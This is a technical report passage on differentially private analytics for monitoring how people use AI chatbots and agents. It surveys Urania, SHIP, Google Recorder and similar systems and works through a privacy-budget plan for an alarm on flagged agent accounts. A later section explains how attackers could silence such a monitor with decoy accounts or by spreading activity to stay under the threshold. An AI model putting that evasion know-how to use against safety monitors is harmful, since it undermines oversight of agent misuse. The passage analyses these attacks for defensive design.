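Anthropic then gave outsiders more access. In a pilot described in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. They received only summaries and totals, which Anthropic also published. Anthropic's staff reviewed every cluster by hand before sharing it, and removed or edited 1.8% to 3.3% of the clusters in each study.

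Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes an audit by a privacy laboratory at Imperial College London. The auditors had two weeks, the published clusters and $1,000 in Claude credits. They could not identify any user, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially and to run the same test on future releases.

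Anthropic thinks an outsider could plant conversations in a study, but that the result wouldn't be worth the effort, because the outsider wouldn't know the research question or dates in advance and the planted conversations would have to be randomly sampled and then pass human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design before it runs. They also argue that malicious groups already send AI systems very large numbers of conversations, and that an audit should assume a stronger attacker than the one who seems most practical today.

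Anthropic's argument would be weaker for a continuous monitor, such as one that reports every hour, because the schedule is known and the questions stay the same. Manual review would also be difficult to sustain. Anthropic found the pilot slow and demanding, and said that repeating privacy reviews as researchers refined their questions would have made the studies infeasible.

Anthropic also argues that combining studies is not an effective way to identify people, because each study draws its own random sample from its own period. It would reconsider this for research that follows usage over time, as a monitor does. If a weekly study samples 1% of conversations and someone has one revealing conversation a week, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them will be sampled within a year. Sampling makes exposure less likely each week, but it does not limit how much a summary can reveal about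 someone in the sample.

### Urania: a summary written from noisy keyword counts

Google's Urania shows that a system like Clio can have a formal guarantee. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, prevent the model that writes the summaries from seeing any conversation:

1. A language model condenses each conversation to a sentence, and the program converts the sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
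2. A differentially private clustering method finds the centres of groups of similar conversations. The program assigns each conversation to the nearest centre but never publishes the assignments.
3. The program adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips clusters whose noisy size is too small.
4. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a language model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list. The program counts the keywords, adds noise and keeps the most common ones.
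5. A language model writes the cluster's title and summary from those keywords alone.

The last step is post-processing, so it uses no privacy budget. Even if the model does not follow its instructions, its output can reveal only what the noisy keywords contain. The total ε is the sum of the ε used for clustering, cluster sizes and keyword counts. Because each conversation belongs to one cluster, adding clusters does not increase the total.

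In the main experiments, Liu and colleagues also used an ε of 1 to choose the list of about 200 keywords from the data. The strictest setting used 2 for clustering and 1 each for the cluster sizes, keyword counts and keyword list, for a total of 5. The loosest used 10 for clustering, 5 for the keyword counts and 1 each for the cluster sizes and keyword list, for a total of 17.

The researchers compared Urania's summaries with those from a simplified, non-private version of Clio, using a public set of chatbot conversations. They measured topic coverage, the share of topics in the non-private summaries that Urania also found.

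| Total ε, including the keyword list | Topic coverage |
|---|---|
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |
| No privacy noise | 91% |

As ε fell from 17 to 5, the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Between the two loosest settings, Urania lost 11% of its summaries but 36% of its topic coverage. Liu and colleagues suspect that the clustering method systematically omits some types of conversation, but they could not tell which. This is a serious problem for a warning system, because a new kind of attack starts as a rare topic. A fixed keyword list may also lack a term for the new attack.

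When language models compared the two sets of summaries, they picked Urania's 62% to 70% of the time. This is weak evidence that Urania's summaries are good, because both sets scored below 1.4 out of 5 when a model graded them separately. In one example, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, and Urania filed the conversation under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

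### How well does Urania resist attacks?

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the summaries revealed the presence of one sensitive conversation among 100. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect detection. At an ε of 21, Urania scored 0.53 and the non-private system 0.58. *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) presents this as evidence of significantly stronger protection. But the test had only 200 runs, half of them with the sensitive conversation, so each score has a standard error of about 0.04 and the difference could easily be due to chance.

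The CLIOPATRA study provides better evidence. The attacker's confident answers were always right against Clio. Against Urania, they were right 15% to 51% of the time at ε = 25, depending on the models, and 58% to 100% of the time at ε = 50. Even a very large ε therefore reduced the leak, but 50 was too large to stop it reliably.

Urania's guarantee covers one conversation. The paper leaves it to future work to protect everything a user does and to update the results as new conversations arrive.

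### Two million conversations at an ε of 0.04

In November 2026, Google published a much larger application of Urania with a far smaller ε. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 2.1 million conversations from 90 days in early 2026 in which people used Google's Nano Banana models to create or edit images. The researchers sorted the conversations into about 800 clusters and measured 21 features, such as whether the user asked to change the lighting. They did not look at any images or individual prompts.

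The published statistics together have an ε of at most 0.04, with δ = 0 and one conversation as the privacy unit. At that level, a reader who starts with a 50% suspicion about one conversation can end with at most a 51% suspicion.

The researchers sampled conversations at random, which makes a small ε easier to achieve because most conversations never enter the analysis. For example, if an analysis has an ε of 1 and each conversation has a 2.4% chance of entering it, the overall ε is about 0.04. The lower ε holds only if nobody learns which conversations were sampled.

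The noise limited what Tucker-Ray and colleagues could find. They wanted to compare how people write prompts for different purposes, using word count, word length and the shares of nouns and adjectives. They found hints of differences but could not make precise comparisons. They could still see broad patterns, such as the large share of social media images that include people.

The study was a single release, and its total privacy loss covers only the statistics in that paper. Another study of the same conversations would add to the loss. The guarantee also applies per conversation, so someone with 100 image conversations in those 90 days has a combined ε of up to 4. That could raise a suspicion about the person's overall habits from 50% to 98%.

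### A private table that analysts can reuse

An organisation can avoid using more of its privacy budget on each new question by publishing a privacy-protected dataset once. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) starts with the questions that analysts expect to ask. A language model works out which attributes the answers require, such as the type of task and the format the user wanted. The system then builds a tree of categories for each attribute, adding noise before deciding which categories from the data to keep. A language model suggests further categories that the noise may have hidden. Finally, the system publishes an artificial table with approximately the same combinations of categories as the real conversations.

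Analysts can query this table as often as they like with no further privacy loss. In tests on WildChat at ε = 1, SHIP answered 63% of factual questions correctly, compared with 45% for the best alternative and 6% for Urania. The comparison with Urania favours SHIP, because SHIP is designed for answering questions and Urania for open-ended exploration. The reference answers also used a three-level tree of categories like SHIP's, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge as a possible source of bias.

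Accuracy did not improve steadily as the privacy budget ε grew. It was 53% at ε = 5 and 59% at ε = 10, so much of the error probably came from the language models or from how they built the categories.

The table works poorly for sequences. Chen and colleagues used it to study how users moved from one topic to another within a conversation, but it contained too many short paths and missed the longer ones, even at ε = 10. Each long path is rare, so noise hides it even though the individual topics are common. Agent sessions are long sequences of steps, and the order can matter. For example, reading a password file and then sending a message outside the company is more suspicious than either action alone.

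A reused table would not include attacks that began after it was made, so a monitor would need a new table for each period. The privacy guarantee covers one record, so a person who appears in every table loses more privacy each time.

### Recorder: only noisy totals leave the hardware

Google's system for its Recorder app goes further by limiting what Google itself can see. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how the company learns what people record, such as meetings or reminders. If a user opts in, their phone encrypts some transcripts and uploads them. The server can decrypt them only inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that even the server's operator should not be able to inspect. There, a language model sorts each transcript into a topic, and a program counts the transcripts in each topic and adds noise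 to the totals. Only the noisy totals leave the environment.

Before uploading anything, each phone checks that the system's code and rules appear in a public log. Outsiders can also inspect the code, so the system requires less trust than the central model usually does. Google can change what it asks about the transcripts without weakening the guarantee, because the noise depends only on how much one upload can affect the totals. A warning system also needs to be able to change its questions when a new threat appears.

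Lagzdin and Ramage's published example gives an ε of 1 for each user. But *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) treats each upload as a separate privacy unit. The two agree only if each person contributes one upload to the analysis. Someone who contributes one upload to each weekly report has a total ε of up to 52 after a year.

Recorder is the only system here whose published design keeps a record of budget use between releases. The service that holds the decryption keys also limits how often each upload can contribute to a result, and an operator who erased the record of budget use would also destroy the keys. This stops Google from analysing an old upload repeatedly, but it doesn't limit how many new uploads a person contributes. Cheu and colleagues plan to let organisations combine uploads into larger units, such as everything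 one user sends in a week, but the budget for a weekly unit would still renew each week.

The hardware also has weaknesses. An attacker may be able to learn something from a program's timing or pattern of memory use, and the system does not yet protect against this.

### Measuring safety classifiers on phones

Google plans to apply a stronger version of this design to SafetyCore, an Android service that supports safety features such as detecting unwanted content on the phone. Gascón and Raykova (2026) announced the plan in May in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*. Of the systems here, the planned system is closest in purpose to counting flags, because Google wants to know how well its classifiers catch threats across many devices.

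Each phone sends one encrypted message. The server adds the messages together while they are still encrypted, and small groups of phones hold the information needed to decrypt the total, which already has noise added. Google's server never decrypts an individual phone's data, even inside the protected hardware, so encryption still protects each phone's data if someone breaks into that hardware.

The announcement gives no ε, privacy unit or renewal period. Google wants to keep adjusting the classifiers as threats change, which suggests it will measure repeatedly. Encryption prevents Google from reading one phone's report, but only the noise and the privacy budget limit what a long series of totals reveals about that phone's owner.

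### What the guarantees would mean for a regular user

Suppose someone contributes ten records a week for a year, or 520 in total, and each record enters exactly one release. The table shows how the published guarantees would add up if each system ran continuously with the same settings. It leaves out δ, which would grow faster than ε.

| System | Release so far | Unit | ε per unit | Total for 520 records | Loss tracked across releases? |
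|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Insights | Separate studies | None | None | No bound | No |
| Urania, strictest test | One-off | One conversation | 5 | 2,600 | No |
| Image-generation study | One-off | One conversation | 0.04 | 21 | Only within the study |
| SHIP, strictest test | One-off | One record | 1 | 520 | Only within one table |
| Recorder | Designed for repeated use | One upload | 1 | 520 | For each upload, not each person |
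| SafetyCore | Planned | Not stated | Not stated | Unknown | Not stated |

These are worst-case totals, and the real leakage could be far smaller. But even the image study's very small ε gives a regular user little formal protection over a year.

Running Urania every week on new conversations would not increase the privacy loss for any one conversation, because each would enter only one release. But the clusters would change from week to week, making trends hard to follow. Reusing the old cluster centres would keep the counts comparable but would hide a new kind of attack in the nearest old cluster. *CALLIOPE* (2026), a newer method that finds topics without Urania's numerical representations, has the same difficulty. It describes telling genuine new trends from noise, without exhausting the budget, as an open challenge. Its guarantee also covers single records, not people.

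### Does anyone monitor agents with a formal budget?

No published system appears to monitor AI agents and formally account for the privacy loss over time. The nearest example is METR's study in the Anthropic pilot. The study covered about 250,000 conversations with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. METR is using the data to estimate how much time agents save, and Anthropic chose a period that included a model release so that METR could compare usage before and after. The study has no ε. It also excludes business customers and anyone who uses Claude through Anthropic's API, so it would not cover the companies in the running example.

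*Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) measures whether an agent's detailed log, once exported, reveals which customer a task concerned, and whether the log is still useful for finding out what went wrong. The identification test covers one run at a time, so it does not measure how the risk grows as a provider exports more logs.

Formal privacy budgets exist for the data that agents use. *Agents That Know Too Much* describes budgets for documents that an agent retrieves, examples in its prompt and the data used to train its model. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) works out a budget for an agent that improves its own instructions by learning from a user's history. The design fixes the number of private calls to the model in advance and counts every retry. In one example, 32 calls at ε = 0.025 each use a total of 0.8, and choosing the best instructions uses another 0.3,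 before the agent reads anything from its memory. This budget limits what the agent's behaviour can reveal about the history it learned from. A monitor instead has to protect people from the readers of its reports, and continuous monitoring has no natural point at which the reports stop.

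## How could a budget be planned for a standing warning system on AI agents?

The company in the running example could give every customer account a fixed ε for each quarter and divide it among the figures it wants to publish. The plan below uses round numbers for illustration, not as recommended settings.

### One quarter's ledger

The monitor counts flagged accounts instead of flags, so an account adds at most one to any count, however many agents it runs. The company sets a privacy budget of ε = 3 per account per quarter, with δ = 0, and splits the budget into three equal parts.

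| Use | Releases in 13 weeks | ε | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly totals | 13 | 1 | Noise with a standard deviation of 18 |
| Hourly alarm | At most two alerts in 2,184 checks | 1 | Error margin of 193 accounts, with a 5% chance of failure |
| Breakdowns after an alert | At most two | 1 | Noise with a standard deviation of 2.8 in each cell |

Each weekly total gets an ε of 1/13, so its Laplace noise has a scale of 13. If the system flags 1,000 accounts in a typical week, that scale is 1.3% of the total.

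The alarm uses the sparse vector technique, so checks that don't trigger it use none of the privacy budget. The standard bound, which is cautious, gives a 95% chance that the alarm makes no mistakes all quarter on counts more than 193 accounts from the threshold. To meet the targets used earlier for a one-hour jump, the textbook procedure needs a jump of about 100 accounts, and the version with reduced noise needs about 44.

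After each alert, the company can use an ε of 0.5 for a table of that hour's flagged accounts by region. Each account belongs to one region, so the whole table uses 0.5, however many regions it has. To add a second table, by type of attack, the company would have to split the 0.5 between the two, which would double the noise in each to 5.7. It would also have to give each account a single type, because an account listed under three types would lose three times as much privacy.

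With an ε of 3, a reader's suspicion about an account can rise from 50% to at most 95%. An account that is active all year has a total ε of 12, which allows the odds to shift by a factor of up to about 160,000. The advanced composition formula gives a larger total at these values. Like any renewed budget, this one protects long-term habits poorly.

The next table shows what other choices would cost.

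| Plan | Noise in each total | Alarm's error margin | Noise in each breakdown cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 18 | 193 | 2.8 |
| Daily totals instead of weekly | 129 | 193 | 2.8 |
| Ten alerts instead of two | 18 | 1,094 | 14 |
| Total ε of 1 a year instead of 12 | 221 | 2,300 | 34 |

Gaussian noise would reduce the 129 for daily totals to about 40, but would mean accepting a δ of one in a million. The reduced-noise alarm is more efficient for ten alerts, though it would need a jump of about 154 accounts instead of 44. Still, a company that expects ten real campaigns a quarter might do better to publish more detailed totals and let readers set their own alarms.

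### When later questions depend on earlier answers

Planners can't list every release and its privacy loss in advance, because analysts choose their follow-up questions after they see an alert. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) introduced two tools for this situation. A privacy filter checks each proposed release and stops access before the total privacy loss exceeds a preset limit. A privacy odometer has no preset limit and reports an upper bound on the loss so far.

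They proved that adding up the values of ε works for both filters and odometers, even if an analyst picks each ε after seeing earlier answers. The advanced composition formula assumes that someone fixed the number of releases and their epsilons beforehand, so it doesn't cover an analyst who keeps asking until a noisy answer passes some level. Their own filter's limit grows at the same rate as the advanced formula, though with worse constants, and they showed that an odometer sometimes cannot match that rate.

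The illustrative plan tracks its budget by simple addition. Suppose the first alert comes at the end of week 6, and the company publishes a breakdown and restarts the alarm. The odometer then reads 1.96, the sum of 0.46 for six weekly totals, 0.5 for the breakdown and 1 for the alarm. The alarm has used its full share because each of its two runs uses 0.5, even if the run produces no alert.

Analysts now want two more breakdowns at 0.5 each. A filter that checks only the overall limit of 3 would approve both, bringing the total to 2.96. It would then have to refuse all seven remaining weekly totals, because each uses 0.077. The company therefore needs a limit for each part of the plan as well as the overall one. With those limits, the filter approves one of the breakdowns and refuses the other.

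A filter lets the company promise customers a maximum privacy loss before the quarter starts. *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity* (2025) points out that an odometer doesn't provide this advance guarantee. The odometer's reading is therefore better suited to planning.

Analysts could also decide how accurate an answer must be, then use as little of the privacy budget as possible to reach that accuracy. *Agents That Know Too Much* recommends this approach for answers used to make important decisions. If responders need each regional count to be within ten accounts of the true number 95% of the time, an ε of 0.3 is enough, which leaves 0.2 for another question.

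The budget could last longer if each published number used up only the privacy loss it actually caused, which is often less than its ε. Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon (2026), in *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers*, constructed cases in which a filter that uses the actual answers can allow arbitrarily more releases than one that tracks only which mechanisms ran. But when such a filter stops depends on the private data, so stopping also leaks information, and they warn that natural-looking rules of this kind can break the privacy guarantee. *Realisation-Level Privacy Filtering* (2026) presents a filter that accounts for this leak. For a monitor that outsiders have to trust, it is simpler to deduct the full ε for every release. Anyone can then work out the remaining budget from the published releases, so a refusal reveals nothing new.

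The three parts of the plan also run side by side while new data arrive. An attacker could read Monday's total, change what its agents do, and watch how the alarm responds. Henzinger, Safavi and Vadhan (2024) proved in *Concurrent Composition for Differentially Private Continual Mechanisms* that the privacy losses still add up in the usual way against such an attacker, and that a filter valid for single releases remains valid here.

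They found one exception, which is a reason to keep δ at zero. Suppose the company ran a separate alarm for each group of customers and, because no account is in two groups, counted the loss from only one alarm. This is correct for any number of alarms when δ = 0, but with a positive δ the guarantee can fail if the number of alarms has no limit and attackers can influence the data as it arrives.

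### One budget for all recipients

The company might want to give a separate budget to each recipient, such as a government agency or another AI company. LinkedIn does this for marketers and assumes that they don't share answers. Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Big Bird* that separate budgets can fail even if recipients don't share answers.

If the recipients also share an overall limit, a refusal can reveal information. Suppose several agencies each ask a first question that uses little of the privacy budget, and follow up only if the answer is high. A high count then uses up the shared limit sooner, so a newcomer who has used none of the budget can infer from a refusal that the count was probably high.

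The other failure can happen without a shared limit. If one agency acts on the figures it receives and customers change their behaviour as a result, the new data carry traces of those figures to every other recipient. In both cases, the extra privacy loss can grow in proportion to the number of recipients. The remedy is to count every release against a single total, whoever receives it.

### Software that enforces the limits

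Software can take over part of this work. Finkbeiner and Scheerer built a monitor at CISPA, a German research centre for information security, that works out where to add noise and how much. The operator writes down how each statistic follows from the incoming data and marks the ones to publish. The program then does the following:

1. It traces how far one input event can change each statistic, including through overlapping time windows.
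2. It picks places to add noise so that every route from the private data to a published figure passes through exactly one of them.
3. It sets the noise at each place from the largest possible change and the chosen ε.

Every step after the noise is added is post-processing. No single place to add noise is best for all statistics, so the program offers several rules of thumb, such as adding it just after the first sum or average.

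The analysis more than doubled the time needed to prepare a monitor, but the slowest of seven examples took 1.4 seconds, and an operator has to run the analysis only once. The researchers also tested the monitor on simulated passenger reports of crowding on three bus lines, running it 1,500 times at ε = 1. The results were close to the true values during the day and varied more at night, when fewer passengers sent reports.

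The default guarantee is event-level, so it protects only what an event contains, not whether or when it happened. Because a flag monitor has to keep the existence of a flag private, the company would have to feed in a value for every session, with 1 for a flag and 0 for no flag, instead of feeding in an event only when the classifier raises a flag. To protect whole accounts, the company could add a first stage that combines everything an account does into one event, which the researchers suggest for user-level privacy.

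The CISPA monitor sets its noise before it starts and does not manage a budget for questions that analysts think of later. *Separating Intelligence from Inference*, a proposed standard, describes a telemetry design with an accountant for this, which adds up the privacy loss and blocks any transmission that would exceed a maximum chosen by whoever sets up the system. The design also requires at least 1,000 noisy reports before sending a batch.

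An accountant needs a reliable record of past spending. Jin, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Do Not Forget*, found that most of the existing systems they examined kept the balance only in working memory or not at all, so a crash could erase it. A stored balance can also be wrong if someone restores an old copy or starts two servers from the same copy. Readers can then get more answers than the budget allows and average away the noise.

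Their system records both the new balance and the noisy answer before it sends the answer. If it crashes before sending, it can send the saved answer. Recomputing it would draw new noise and give the reader a second sample. Depending on the query, answers took 1.1 to 3.2 times as long as in an unprotected version, which would hardly matter for weekly totals.

The system is meant for data owners who do not trust the server that holds their data. The company in the running example holds the raw log, so it could cheat without altering the ledger. The more likely danger for this company is an accident, such as restoring a backup that makes a quarter's used budget available again.

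### When the budget runs out

Suppose the alarm raises its second alert at the end of week 8. Five weeks remain, and the company has not yet published the second breakdown. It has four options.

| Response | What it means here | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | No more alerts for five weeks | Organisations that rely on the warnings, and anyone attacked in that time |
| Coarsen | Skip the second breakdown and use its ε of 0.5 for a third alert | Responders, who know that an attack is happening but not where |
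| Renew early | Start the next budget of 3 now | Customers, whose accounts can lose up to 6 within one quarter |
| Override | Publish an extra figure and record the excess | Customers included in that figure |

If the company stops, it should announce that the alarm is off. Otherwise, readers may take five weeks without an alert as good news. The announcement uses no budget, because readers can already count the alerts.

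Coarsening is often the best first step. A third alert at an ε of 0.5 would have an error margin of about 167 for the remaining weeks, slightly smaller than before because fewer checks remain. The company could also keep the breakdown and replace the last five weekly totals with one five-week total, freeing an ε of 0.31 for a third alert with a margin of about 270.

Renewing the budget early is easy to repeat, and if every quarter ended after eight weeks, the yearly ε would rise from 12 to 19.5. Borrowing from the next quarter is safer because it keeps the yearly total at 12. The company could take 0.5 from the next quarter's alarm, which would leave that quarter with one alert.

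An override makes sense if a severe attack is under way and the other options are too slow. The company should decide in advance who can approve an override, the largest extra ε allowed, and how soon it will tell customers, and put this in a written rule. One extra alert at 0.5 would bring the yearly total to 12.5. An exact count has no finite ε, so the company should record that the guarantee no longer holds for the accounts in that count.

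The reason for an override can also leak information. If staff announce an override after seeing a surge in the raw log, the announcement reveals the surge. The rule could avoid this by allowing overrides only after a public event, such as a published alert or a victim's report. But that would block overrides for attacks that only the staff can see, so for those attacks the company has to allow the override, accept the leak and record it.

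### Attackers who use up the alerts

An attacker can silence the alarm by setting it off with decoys. In an otherwise quiet hour, about 100 decoy accounts that behave suspiciously would reliably trigger the textbook version. After doing this twice, the attacker can begin the real attack with no risk of a public alert that quarter. A more sensitive alarm takes fewer decoys to trigger, so the version that catches jumps of 44 accounts needs only 44.

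The company could hold back the second alert until week 7, so that one bad day cannot use up the whole quarter's budget. It could also limit how many new accounts count towards any alert, for example to 30. The attacker would then need older accounts, which take time to build up or money to buy. Removing one account would still change the count by at most one, so the privacy guarantee would stay the same. But a real attack launched entirely from new accounts would not trigger an alert either.

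In *Big Bird*, Tholoniat and colleagues tested a similar defence for a planned web standard in which browsers report whether adverts lead to purchases and each device has a privacy budget. A malicious site can use up that budget by sending visitors through many fake domains. The defence gives each site a quota and limits how many sites can draw on the budget after a single user action, so an attacker needs many real visits as well as many domains.

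In simulations using real advertising data from 1.4 million devices, honest advertisers' measurements had a median error of 5.2% without an attack. An attacker with 25 fake domains raised the error to 48.5% when the devices had a shared budget but no quotas, and to only 5.5% with well-chosen quotas. The error was 28.6% against an attacker who knew how much quota was left on every device. Very small quotas raised the error to 14% even without an attack, and large ones let it reach about 20% during an attack.

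The draft standard now includes this design. The comparison with a flag monitor is loose, because the advertising attackers ask questions, while someone attacking the monitor creates the data. But in both cases, using up the budget should require something that is hard to fake.

Attackers may also spread their activity out to avoid an alert. If a campaign uses a different set of 40 accounts each hour for a day, each hourly rise is too small to catch reliably, but the weekly total rises by 960 accounts, more than 50 times the standard deviation of its noise. Readers would notice that rise, though perhaps almost a week late. If the same 40 accounts act every hour, the weekly total rises by only 40, which could easily pass for noise or an ordinary busy week.

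An attacker can also split the work across so many sessions that none looks suspicious on its own. The classifier then flags nothing, so a better counter or a larger budget would not help.

### What the provider's own staff can see

The budget limits what outsiders can learn from published figures, but it does not restrict the provider's safety staff, who can read the raw log. Finkbeiner and Scheerer likewise assume that the monitor is trustworthy and protect only the outputs marked as public.

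The company can therefore run a second, internal alarm on exact counts, with no noise and no limit on alerts. Decoys would waste the staff's time but could not switch this alarm off. It could also catch a large attack from a single account, which the public alarm must miss.

The separation fails when staff visibly act on what they have seen in the raw log. Suppose they notice one firm's agents behaving strangely and lower the public alarm's threshold that afternoon. The ledger shows no new spending, but the change reveals that something happened. The company can prevent this by setting public thresholds from published figures alone, or by fixing them for the whole quarter.

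Some warnings have to be given outside the privacy budget. If staff find that an agent is breaking into a hospital's network, they should call the hospital, and the call is useful only if it identifies the attack. The company needs a separate written policy for such disclosures and should tell customers that the published ε does not cover them.

Customers also need protection from the staff. Access controls, logs of who read what, and short retention periods can reduce misuse, but none provides a privacy guarantee measured by ε. A stronger option is to keep the raw log inside protected hardware, as Google does for its Recorder app, and show most staff only noisy figures. Those figures would need their own entries in the ledger, and the privacy losses add up for an employee who sees both the internal and public figures.
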